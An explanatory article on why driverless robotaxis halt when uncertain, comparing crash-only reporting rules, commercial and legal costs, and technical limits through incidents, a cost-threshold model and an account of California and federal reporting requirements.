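# Why robotaxis halt when uncertain: crash-only reporting compared with commercial and legal costs

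## What happens when a robotaxi halts because it is uncertain?

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with no human driver in the car. Companies have carried paying riders in robotaxis in San Francisco since 2022 and now do so in a growing number of other American cities. When the software cannot decide how to interpret the road ahead, the car often stops where it is and waits for a person to help. Some of these waits last long enough to block a street, though the companies say most last seconds. A stall is an unplanned stop after which the car does not move on when it should.

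A typical stall happened in Chandler, Arizona, in 2021. Joel Johnson, who films his robotaxi rides for YouTube, was in the back of a driverless car from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Johnson told the television station ABC15 that the car tried to turn right but couldn't because there was a row of traffic cones in the lane. He called rider support, and Waymo sent a roadside crew. The Verge (2021) reported that when the crew arrived, the car started to drive away, then pulled over and blocked a three-lane road.

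Cones are a common source of trouble because their meaning depends on how someone has laid them out. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses an odd cone layout as its main example. The car sends a remote worker a question about which lane the cones close. The worker can watch live video from the car's cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D picture of what the sensors have detected. The worker may reply only that the left lane is closed or, in harder cases, suggest a path. The software checks the reply against current sensor data and can reject it. In remote assistance like this, unlike remote driving, the car keeps driving itself throughout.

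May Mobility, Motional, Waymo and other operators described much the same arrangement in letters to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. A Motional car comes to a controlled stop, then sends its remote staff the context and a proposed plan, which they approve or replace. Tesla is an exception because its remote staff may drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office based on the companies' answers.

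The car then waits for an answer. Waymo told Senator Markey that answers take seconds on average, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests on their own before an answer arrives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 cars. That ratio works as long as requests are short and do not all come at once. Outsiders cannot check how often the cars need help, because all seven companies that Markey asked refused to disclose it.

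A stall ends when the car resumes driving or when someone comes to remove it, which is called retrieval. Waymo tells its riders to stay belted in while support staff call through the car's speakers. If the car cannot continue, a worker in a yellow vest arrives "within a few minutes", unlocks the doors and drives the rider to the destination. Police officers, firefighters and tow drivers also retrieve cars, sometimes after a long wait. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who sat behind two motionless Waymos for 50 minutes before she called the police.

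### Companies, regulators and dates

Most of the evidence on stalls comes from two fleets, Cruise and Waymo. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began selling night-time rides in San Francisco in 2022 with fewer than 100 cars. Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States, with about 500,000 paid trips a week as of August 2026.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, oversees vehicle safety and recalls. Its Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. California also requires two permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the state's roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then decides whether a company may carry passengers in them. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), issued as a proposal in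 September, describes this division of responsibility.

- June 2022: the CPUC grants Cruise the first permit for paid driverless rides. Driverless passenger service becomes widespread late that year.
- August to October 2023: the CPUC approves paid driverless service by both Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco. Ten weeks later the DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits, after one of its cars drags a pedestrian.
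- November and December 2024: the CPUC orders companies to report stalls as well as crashes, and General Motors stops funding Cruise's robotaxis.
- December 2025: a power failure puts out traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stop at intersections.
- 2026: Waymo reaches nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas by August. In November several of them stall on flooded San Francisco streets.

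The flood comes from Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), which relayed a local blog.

### Four kinds of stop

From the sidewalk, one stationary robotaxi with its hazard lights blinking looks much like another. The causes differ, though, and so do the remedies.

Most stops are routine, such as when the car halts at a red light, yields to someone, or lets a passenger out. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) excludes these from its count of stalls. A routine stop can still become a stall if the light turns green and the car doesn't move.

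When a robotaxi waits for confirmation, its software has a plan but does not act on it until a person agrees. Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC the example of a traffic signal that has lost power. Its cars are designed to treat such a signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they request confirmation and stay where they are until the answer comes. Waymo also told Senator Markey that a car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed. Part of this waiting therefore comes from a rule that Waymo wrote and can change.

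A minimal risk condition is the low-risk state, usually a stop, that a driverless car must reach by itself when its driving system fails. California's regulations require this capability. The California Public Utilities Commission noted that the car ideally pulls over out of traffic but sometimes stops in an active lane. A lost data connection can trigger the same response. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if the connection drops during a support session, and Waymo's look for a place to pull over. Engineers use "fallback" for everything a car does when it cannot continue driving normally, from pulling over to requesting help.

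Companies have differed on when a wait becomes a minimal risk condition. Cruise told San Francisco officials in 2022 that a car uncertain of the best response fell back to a minimal risk condition, and that only field staff could then move it, according to CBS News' *San Francisco slams GM Cruise plan to add 5,000 robotaxis*. Uncertainty that would have led a Waymo car to send a question could therefore leave a Cruise car waiting for staff to retrieve it. The City and County of San Francisco's *Supplemental Comments & Updated Recommendations* (2023) describes Cruise cars that reacted so slowly to street conditions that they looked paralyzed, including two that blocked traffic at construction cones at 4th and Bryant Streets. Cruise did not class these incidents as minimal risk conditions, so a count of those conditions would have missed them.

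The last kind is a stop after suspected contact. A human driver who may have hit someone has to stop, and robotaxis follow the same principle. A Waymo is designed to pull over when it detects a collision, whether or not remote staff have confirmed one. The trigger can be slight. When ten Cruise cars stalled in San Francisco's North Beach in August 2023, Cruise first blamed a music festival for overloading the phone network. It later attributed the start of the trouble to a pedestrian who deliberately touched a car, which reacted as if it had crashed. City officials doubted that one touch could explain backups on two streets. Such a stop is also a minimal risk condition in regulatory terms, but no part has failed and the road ahead may be clear. Better recognition of traffic cones would therefore not prevent it.

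A robotaxi halts out of uncertainty when it waits for confirmation or when confusion, rather than a fault or a bump, triggers a fallback. California uses a wider category, the stoppage event, which is any stop of a set length from which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance, whatever the cause.

### Why a stop in a live lane can be dangerous

A stationary car cannot run anyone over, which is a large part of the case for stopping when in doubt, but stopping shifts the risk to other people. Fortune (2025) described drivers swerving around Waymos that had stopped in the middle of intersections during the power failure. In 2022, callers to San Francisco's emergency line reported drivers using the sidewalk to get past stalled Cruise cars. The city added that Cruise cars often stopped diagonally across more than one lane. Its officials concluded that most of the incidents reported to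 them were unexpected stops whose risk was not minimal, though they acknowledged that the complaints they relied on were not a systematic record.

Halted robotaxis can get in the way of emergency crews. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* examined a 2023 case in which a Cruise car stood for more than six minutes at a scene where an ambulance was trying to leave with a patient. Cruise argued that the ambulance had room to pass. The article left that question open but criticized how the cars had handled the situation either way. Even a car that blocks nobody takes up the crew's attention. San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, reported that staff at one scene with several stopped robotaxis could not tell from outside whether the cars would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and their patients. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi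 risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the concern that hundreds of frozen cars could block the way during an earthquake or fire.

Stalls can also lead to more stalls. A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that robotaxis in the power failure were blocking other robotaxis. On July 4, 2026, Waymos stalled in the crowds around San Francisco's fireworks, and some ran out of battery. Tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic, and clearing them took two hours, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

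Driving on is also hazardous. Federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car wrong information. In May 2026 another Waymo entered a closed freeway lane and accelerated to highway speed past a construction crew, according to its passenger in a New York Times article republished by The Star. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, by Potter, describes another that edged toward a gap in a line of patrol cars that November, until officers closed it. Every company therefore has to choose, explicitly or not, a stopping threshold, the estimated chance of a crash above which the car stops. Lowering the threshold causes more stalls but reduces the risk taken at speed.

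### Three explanations

One explanation for why robotaxis stop so readily is crash-only reporting, meaning rules that make companies report collisions but not stalls or blocked roads. If only crashes go into a government database, a company has reason to make its cars stop at a low level of uncertainty, even if they block traffic more often. The rules did have this gap. San Francisco told NHTSA in 2023 that it knew of no state or federal agency collecting data on the new hazards, SFMTA complained to the CPUC of "large gaps" in what regulators could learn, and the CPUC conceded in 2024 that its programs had not required detailed information on stalls.

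The reporting gap explains the halts only if companies had the reported numbers in mind when they designed the cars' behavior, and if the cars could have driven on more often without an unacceptable number of crashes. If the explanation is right, stalls should also have fallen once they became reportable, and by more than better software alone would reduce them.

The next explanation is commercial and legal costs. A stall costs the company money whether or not any agency counts it. The company sends a crew, loses the car's earnings, annoys a rider, and may face a lawsuit or trouble over its permits. If those costs are high, crash-only reporting mattered less, because the company already had good reason to avoid stalls. But costs can also lead to halting, since a company that expects one crash to cost as much as thousands of stalls will accept a great many stalls to prevent it. This explanation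 assumes that enough of the cost of stalls falls on the company rather than on the drivers stuck behind the car, and that the people who tune the software respond to it. If so, stalls should decline as retrieval bills grow, with or without a new reporting rule.

The third possibility is that the cars stop because they cannot yet do better. If so, the software could not tell a safe path from an unsafe one when it stopped, and a higher threshold would have led to crashes rather than smoother traffic. Motional's experience is consistent with this. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles; after the company improved lane changing and other avoidance maneuvers, about 6% did. These are shares of all interactions, so they do not show how far the total fell. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in autonomous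 vehicles, told The New York Times, in the article that The Star republished, that the technology has difficulty detecting when it is in a novel situation. If he is right, adjusting the threshold would have limited benefit, because the estimate it is applied to is unreliable.

Some halting was a choice, though. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), written after the power failure, Waymo explained that it had set up its confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now revising them. According to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas went further at an NHTSA forum, saying that at certain times and places the car should rely on its own reading and proceed without waiting for a reply.

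Technical limits, costs and reporting rules can all contribute to these halts. Technical limits make the software uncertain, and the car stops when that uncertainty passes a threshold set by the company. Costs and reporting rules both affect where the company sets that threshold. It is unclear how many stalls would have been avoided if regulators had counted them from the start, or if companies had paid the full cost of blocking streets, and how many would have continued until the software improved.

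## How could reporting rules or costs change the point at which a car stops?

A simple decision model shows where reporting rules and costs could enter. Suppose a robotaxi reaches an odd arrangement of cones and can either drive on or stop. Let p be the chance of a crash if it proceeds, and q the chance that something hits it if it stops. Let C be what a crash costs the company and S what a stall costs it. Driving on has an expected cost of p × C. Stopping has an expected cost of q × C + S, because the company pays for the stall every time and for a crash only occasionally. Driving on is therefore cheaper when

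(p − q) × C < S.

Dividing by C gives the stopping threshold, which is q + S/C. If p is higher than that, stopping is cheaper.

The figures in the table below are invented, and they assume that q is close to zero.

| Case | Cost of a crash (C) | Cost of a stall (S) | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200,000 | $20 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stalls cost twice as much | $200,000 | $40 | 1 in 5,000 |
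| Crashes cost half as much again | $300,000 | $20 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Both costs double | $400,000 | $40 | 1 in 10,000 |

Doubling S doubles the threshold, and raising C to $300,000 lowers it by a third. Doubling both costs leaves the threshold unchanged, because it depends only on their ratio.

Research on AI systems that can pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer uses the same comparison. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) describes the standard rule as handing a case over when the probability of an error multiplied by its cost exceeds the cost of review.

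### What goes into each cost

The cost of a crash, C, includes repairs, injury claims and lawsuits. It also includes the consequences of reporting the crash to NHTSA, such as bad publicity or an investigation. The cost of a stop, S, includes refunds, lost fares and the crew that retrieves the car, plus the consequences of a stall report where regulators require one. Both include the risk to the company's permit, since a regulator can object to blocked streets as well as to collisions.

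Crash-only reporting adds only to the cost of a crash (C), so it lowers the threshold and produces more stalls. A duty to report stalls adds to the cost of a stall (S), which raises the threshold and produces fewer. The same added cost has less effect when the original cost is larger. In the invented example, a reporting duty that adds $2,000 to the cost of a crash raises C by 1% and lowers the threshold by about 1%, while a duty that adds only $2 to the cost of a stall raises the threshold by 10%. Crash reports would therefore have to lead to something expensive, such as a suspended permit, to change the cars' behavior much, but stall reports could matter even if each one had minor consequences.

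S covers only what the company pays. According to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, at least three Waymos hindered emergency services during the December 2025 power failure, and an ambulance lost 40 minutes. S leaves out such a delay unless the company has to pay for it. If each stall that costs the company $20 also cost other people $60, counting both costs would raise the threshold to 1 in 2,500, four times the company's own. Companies may not pay for all the harm from a crash either, so it isn't obvious from the formula alone whether a company's threshold is too low or too high for the city.

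The chance of being hit while stationary, q, is small on a quiet street and larger on a fast road. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available at the time and need not be safe. Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) said that staying behind another vehicle carries little risk at first, but that long hesitation can make the situation less safe as traffic changes. If q were 1 in 20,000 in the invented example, the threshold would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000.

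Some stops are compulsory. Kröger and Brettin, who study private cars, describe European rules that require a minimal risk maneuver when the system can no longer drive, reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or gets stuck. Under the EU's rules, the car may move off again only after a self-check or a human operator confirms that the cause is gone. The formula doesn't determine whether a car makes these stops, although costs may still influence how broadly a company defines being unable to drive.

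### Waiting for remote assistance

The car usually has a third option, which is to request help and wait. Let W be the cost of the wait, and r the chance that a crash happens anyway, either during the wait or because the remote worker gives a wrong answer. Requesting help is then better than driving on when (p − r) × C exceeds W. Suppose r is close to zero and a wait of a few seconds costs the company 50 cents. If C is $200,000, a request is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 1 in 400,000. When help is quick, it makes sense for the car to request it even when it has very little doubt, which fits Waymo's statement that its cars sometimes send requests when they could confidently proceed.

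W rises when many cars need help at once. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derived the best policy for a language model that can refer questions to a limited pool of human experts. The model should refer a question only if the expected cost of its own error exceeds the marginal cost of the referral. That marginal cost includes the expert's time and the future delay that a longer queue causes. In their example, the experts finish at most one question per round, with probability μ. If holding one question for one round costs h, clearing a queue of b questions costs

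h × b(b + 1) / 2μ.

Clearing a queue of ten costs 55 times as much as clearing a queue of one, so the model should handle more of the doubtful questions itself as the backlog grows.

Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, but a Waymo has passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker's mistake. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* accounts for such mistakes by adding the expected cost of reviewers' errors to the cost of a referral. A robotaxi also occupies the street while it waits, so a long queue for review increases its chance of being hit.

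A queue is stable only if requests arrive more slowly than staff can handle them (*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support*, 2026). Assuming each request takes 30 seconds, Waymo's 70 or so remote staff could answer 140 a minute, or one for each of its 3,000 cars every 21 minutes. If requests came more often, the backlog would keep growing.

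During the San Francisco power failure, Waymo cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. The company reported a spike in confirmation requests, followed by a backlog and delayed answers. A rule that has cars request confirmation however long the queue is would produce that result. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* describes an alternative, which is to accept a slightly higher error rate while reviewers are scarce. In the invented example, once a wait costs $20, the car should request help only if p exceeds 1 in 10,000, which is 40 times the threshold for a 50-cent wait.

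### Changing the threshold or improving perception

Costs and reporting rules don't directly change p, the risk that the software estimates. Changing p requires better perception, which has different effects from changing the threshold.

Suppose 10,000 cone layouts look the same to the software, and driving through all of them would cause ten crashes. The software estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash at each layout. If the car's threshold for stopping is 1 in 10,000, it stops at all of them. Raising the threshold above 1 in 1,000 would eliminate the 10,000 stalls but cause ten crashes. Suppose instead that the company keeps the threshold and improves the software so that it can pick out 500 layouts that include all ten dangerous ones. The car then stops at those 500 and drives safely through the rest, so stalls fall by 95% with no added crashes. Better perception can also prevent crashes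 by flagging dangerous scenes that the older software rated as safe.

*CorrectionPlanner* (2026) tested a driving planner with a component that predicts collisions and triggers a correction when its score passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the component missed about 70% of potential collisions and gave only about a second's warning of those it caught. Lowering the threshold reduced collisions, but the car made less progress. A threshold of 0.75 gave the best balance. Allowing more rounds of correction brought no further gain, partly because the planner got stuck in regions where every nearby option was unsafe.

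*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies safety filters, which check each action a robot's planner proposes and refuse those that look unsafe. It holds the permitted error rate fixed and varies what the robot can distinguish. Situations and actions are grouped together if they look similar in the robot's internal representation. If a group contains both safe and unsafe actions, a filter that gives one verdict per group can block the unsafe ones only by blocking the safe ones too. The paper measures the share of safe actions that fall in such mixed groups, which it calls the overlap.

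The team compared three ways of building the representation in a visual navigation task. The method with the lowest overlap used a separate encoder, a component that condenses camera images, trained only to tell safe from unsafe. At the same permitted error rate, its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. Some doubt will remain without better sensors, because an encoder can't recover what the camera never captured. The task was small and used 64-by-64-pixel images, so it demonstrates the principle but doesn't indicate how much a robotaxi fleet could gain.

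In a real fleet the two changes are hard to separate. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley this was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. In his example, a Waymo will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

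That maneuver avoids a stall by breaking one road rule to satisfy another, and it may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. Police in California could not yet cite a driverless car, so a violation by itself cost Waymo little. In KRWG's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that Waymo had deliberately made the cars more assertive but denied any intention to have them bend the rules. The change looks like a higher threshold for stopping, but better perception could also have let the cars pass obstacles that used to stop them.

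### The freezing robot problem

A planner can also overestimate the risk of every available path. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this as the "freezing robot" problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner rates every path as unsafe and the robot stays put, although it could usually take one of them.

Robots stop partly because of how their planners predict people's movements. Many planners predict each nearby person's movements separately, and the area where that person might be grows as the prediction extends further into the future. In a dense crowd, these areas soon cover all the space in front of the robot. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion".

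More precise predictions help in sparse crowds, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person is going. When people walk toward it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. They would often make room, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't account for this. During one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

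To address this, Trautman modeled how people and robots make room for each other. His tests comprised 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square meter, the best cooperative planner did about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely. A planner without the cooperative model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Raising the threshold for stopping would have been a poor substitute, because a robot that has to move when every path looks bad may choose one almost arbitrarily, which can be dangerous.

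Cars are faster and heavier than a dining-hall robot and must follow lanes and right-of-way rules, so these results can't be applied directly to them. The same mechanism may still have contributed when Waymos stalled in the July 4 crowds. If it did, the cars needed a better model of how pedestrians respond to them. Planning methods can also help. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes planners that prepare for several possible futures and commit to one only when more information arrives. They can drive more smoothly and less cautiously than planners that react to each hazard as it appears.

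### When regulators measure only one task

The formula takes the software as given, but companies also choose what their engineers work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when someone who wants several things done can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may concentrate on the skills tested and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

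Their starkest result is about a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not how carefully he works, and a job done without care is worth nothing. A bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all his effort into speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus.

In the case of robotaxis, the regulator is in the homeowner's position and the company in the contractor's. Under crash-only reporting, avoiding crashes is the measured task and keeping traffic moving is the unmeasured one. The theory suggests that the company will favor the first at the expense of the second, but only if the two compete. In a version with one measured and one unmeasured task, the formula for the best reward on the measured task has this numerator:

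B₁ − B₂ × (K₁₂ / K₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. K₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, and K₂₂ is how fast the cost of the unmeasured task rises as the agent does more of it. (Holmstrom and Milgrom write C instead of K.) The reward should be smaller if K₁₂ is positive, because the tasks compete, and larger if it is negative, because work on one makes the other easier.

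A robotaxi company can reduce crashes by making its cars stop at lower levels of uncertainty, but this causes more stalls. Better recognition of traffic cones helps reduce both crashes and stalls. Crash-only reporting could therefore make a company's cars stop more often in the short run while encouraging perception work that later reduces stalls.

The comparison is imperfect because a regulator doesn't pay the company, and the company has its own reasons to avoid stalls. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking without extra pay. The contractor result also doesn't mean that regulators should stop counting crashes, since they can count stalls too or set limits, such as a permit condition against blocking emergency vehicles. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe limits as a substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure.

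### Do companies really put a price on crashes?

One objection to the model is that engineers write rules, such as "treat a dark signal as a four-way stop", and don't multiply probabilities by dollar amounts. Waymo's published procedures partly support this objection. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether to release new software. It notes that the metrics Waymo uses to guide improvement between releases are not a formal cost function. No criterion automatically outranks the others. A committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company already uses the criteria in its operations.

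Yet the criteria cover both sides of the trade-off. One compares predicted collision rates with a human benchmark. Another, called "Impeded Progress", sets target rates for slowing, improper stops and strandings (stops that end with the car being retrieved). It accounts for delays to other vehicles and for how much these events add to predicted collisions, which corresponds to q in the formula. So Waymo was tracking stalls for its own purposes, regardless of what regulators required.

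A board that weighs these criteria implicitly decides how many stalls are as bad as one crash, even if nobody writes the number down. Suppose the board approves a rule that would prevent 20,000 stalls and add one predicted crash, but rejects another that would prevent 5,000 stalls at the same risk. If it had no other objection to the second rule, it has treated one crash as worse than 5,000 stalls but no worse than 20,000. The model can therefore describe which rules the board approves, even though no engineer used it to write them. Reporting duties and costs would work by changing how many added crashes or stalls the board is willing to accept. Favarò and colleagues publish no target values, so outsiders can't work out the number that Waymo's decisions imply.

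The model fits less well if the board treats a collision target as an absolute limit. Once the fleet reaches that limit, higher stall costs can't raise the threshold further, and only better software will reduce stalls.

Rules can outlast the conditions they were written for, as Waymo's early confirmation checks did, so a company's behavior may reflect the costs it faced years earlier.

Some stalls come from programming errors, not from any weighing of risk. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes tests that found one bug that kept a driving planner from setting off again after halting near a stop sign, and another that left the car motionless near an intersection because of a stopped vehicle ahead. A higher cost per stall would not have made either car move, though it would have given the developer more reason to look for the bugs.

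## What did companies have to report, and did it shape the cars?

Before 2025, a robotaxi company in California had no standing duty to report a stall. It filed crash reports with NHTSA, collision forms with the DMV and quarterly totals with the CPUC. Those agencies could learn of a stall only indirectly, usually through a crash or a complaint.

### The federal order on crashes

NHTSA uses the Standing General Order to get early warning of defects in automated driving. The order applies to companies that NHTSA names, which numbered 106 by May 2026. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Under that definition, a robotaxi that hits and breaks a traffic cone has crashed.

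The definition also covers some robotaxis that don't hit anything. A car counts as involved in a crash if its steering, braking or "other operational performance" contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact. If a driver swerves around a stalled Waymo, hits a parked van and blames the Waymo, the company arguably has to report the crash.

Companies must report a crash only if the automated system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before impact and the end of the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice that answers public comments on the order, explains that the window allows for handovers between a person and the software. Whether a crash involving a stalled car must be reported can depend on why the car stopped. A car waiting for a remote worker's answer still has its driving system engaged, so a collision during the wait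 counts. If a fault has shut the system down and another vehicle hits the car two minutes later, the crash appears to fall outside the order.

Until June 2025, companies had to report every crash of an automated vehicle, however slight. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* compares the old reporting rules with the new ones. Under the old rules, a company had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It also had to file every month, even if it had nothing to report.

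The amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 gives companies five days to report serious crashes, including any that set off an air bag or require a tow truck. Companies include less serious crashes in a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they report a crash only if their own car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

This change removed many minor collisions with stalled cars from the data. NHTSA said it intended the new limits to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. It acknowledged that automated technology can contribute to such crashes, but said reports of minor damage rarely gave it anything to act on. It also declined to collect reports of near misses because that would add to the companies' paperwork.

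San Francisco had warned the CPUC that the federal order would expire in May 2026, but the third amendment, issued in April 2025, extended the duty to report for three years from that date. Federal agencies also need approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect information from the public, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks a valid approval number. The crash reports received a three-year approval in March 2023. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for three more years, with the terms of the order unchanged. Companies were still reporting that spring, and NHTSA's web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, covers crashes reported through May 15, 2026. The agency also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

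The published data include the company's name and the type of vehicle, but not the company's fleet size or the distance it drove, because NHTSA does not require either figure. NHTSA warns readers that the crash counts are not adjusted for fleet size or distance. A company that drives ten times as far as a rival with the same crash rate will have about ten times as many crashes in the table.

### California's forms and totals

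The DMV used two collision forms. A company testing cars had ten days after any collision that caused damage or injury to file form OL-316, which required the exact location, the road conditions and an account of what happened. Once the cars moved from testing to deployment, the stage at which a company can offer a commercial service, the DMV required only form SR-1. This general form covers any vehicle in a crash that injures someone or causes more than $1,000 in damage, and it has no room for such detail.

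Testing companies also had to report disengagements, meaning each time the car left autonomous mode. These reports came closest to recording trouble short of a crash, but deployed cars were exempt. A California bill proposed extending the requirement to deployed cars from July 2025. Even so, the reports would probably have missed many stalls, because a car that halts and asks for remote assistance stays in autonomous mode while it waits.

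The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) collected data every quarter. It says companies in its pilot program, which carried passengers without charging them, reported little more than total mileage, waiting times and occupancy. Companies in its deployment program, which could charge fares, gave details of every trip but only totals for incidents. The totals covered collisions, citations, complaints, assaults, harassment and payouts, as well as pickups and drop-offs more than 18 inches from the curb. The CPUC therefore couldn't tell how often a Cruise car stopped in the middle of the road for no good reason.

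The table shows how these rules apply to three incidents involving a deployed robotaxi. In each, the robotaxi has stalled with its driving system engaged, and nobody is hurt.

| Incident | NHTSA, 2021 to June 2025 | NHTSA since June 2025 | CPUC totals before 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It blocks a lane for ten minutes and nothing hits it | No report | No report | At most, one more complaint |
| Another car bumps it and causes $500 in damage | Crash report | No report | One more collision |
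| Another car hits it and causes $5,000 in damage | Crash report | Crash report | One more collision |

The quarterly complaint totals did not include times or places, so the CPUC could not see whether stalls clustered on particular streets or at particular hours. Its staff could ask a company for details, but the CPUC considered such requests less efficient and less open to the public than regular reports.

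The reporting gap mattered little while few driverless cars carried passengers. Before December 2022, they covered fewer than 10,000 miles in an average three-month period. They covered more than 672,000 miles between June and August 2023, and over two million between March and May 2024. So for most of the period when stalls became a public controversy, nobody outside the companies had a systematic count of them.

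### What the companies and the city wanted counted

In May 2023 Genevieve Shiroma, then a CPUC commissioner, raised the question of new reporting rules, citing robotaxis that had blocked traffic, delayed light rail and obstructed first responders. The CPUC's staff proposed that companies report every minimal risk condition, describing what happened, how long the company took to respond and how any passengers were affected.

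Cruise, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox wanted to report only the cars that someone had to retrieve in person. They pointed out that the DMV requires cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, and argued that doing so does not always indicate a problem. Their trade association, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, argued that data on minimal risk conditions was irrelevant to safety.

San Francisco's transportation agencies wanted broader data than the staff had proposed. They suggested that recording every request for remote assistance could be helpful, even if many requests were harmless, and asked for one clear definition of a reportable event. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance wanted companies to report erratic driving as well.

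The companies had a reasonable objection to the staff's proposal. A car that pulls over after a sensor fails has done what the state requires. Counting that stop against the company gives it some reason to let the next car with a failing sensor keep driving. The proposal would also have missed Cruise's stalls at construction cones, because Cruise did not class them as minimal risk conditions.

But counting only retrievals would have left a larger gap. A car could block a lane for 20 minutes and never appear in the data if a remote worker eventually got it moving. The company would even have had a reason to leave the car there a little longer, hoping to avoid a retrieval.

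In 2023 Waymo argued that the CPUC should not collect data on stops that did not end in a retrieval. That position is also hard to reconcile with how Waymo judges its own software. Its release criteria cover slowing and improper stops as well as strandings, so at least by 2025 it considered such stops worth measuring.

When the CPUC published a draft decision in 2024, Waymo and the trade association warned that the public might misread data on routine stops. The CPUC called this concern premature because it could decide later what to publish and in what form. The association and Zoox also argued that the CPUC was going beyond passenger safety into matters for the DMV and the federal government. The CPUC rejected this argument because it has authority over the companies it permits to carry passengers, and the data would help it assess how stalls affect passenger safety.

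The CPUC adopted the new rules on November 7, 2024, more than 17 months after Shiroma's proposal. The companies won some concessions. Reports are due quarterly instead of monthly, and the CPUC accepted Waymo's suggestion to replace the word "immobilization" with "stoppage event".

### How California defines a stoppage event

The CPUC's definition has three parts:

1. A car operating under a CPUC permit has stopped.
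2. It cannot proceed without outside assistance.
3. The stop lasts for a set time, either 30 seconds or two minutes depending on the report.

Outside assistance includes advice from a remote worker or a visit from company staff, a police officer or anyone else. Time is counted from when the car stops, even if it first stopped for an ordinary reason, until it moves again. If a robotaxi waits at a red light for 25 seconds and then, after the light turns green, waits ten more for a remote worker's answer, it has had a 35-second stoppage event. A stop in the middle of a block does not count as a stoppage event if the car gets its answer after 25 seconds.

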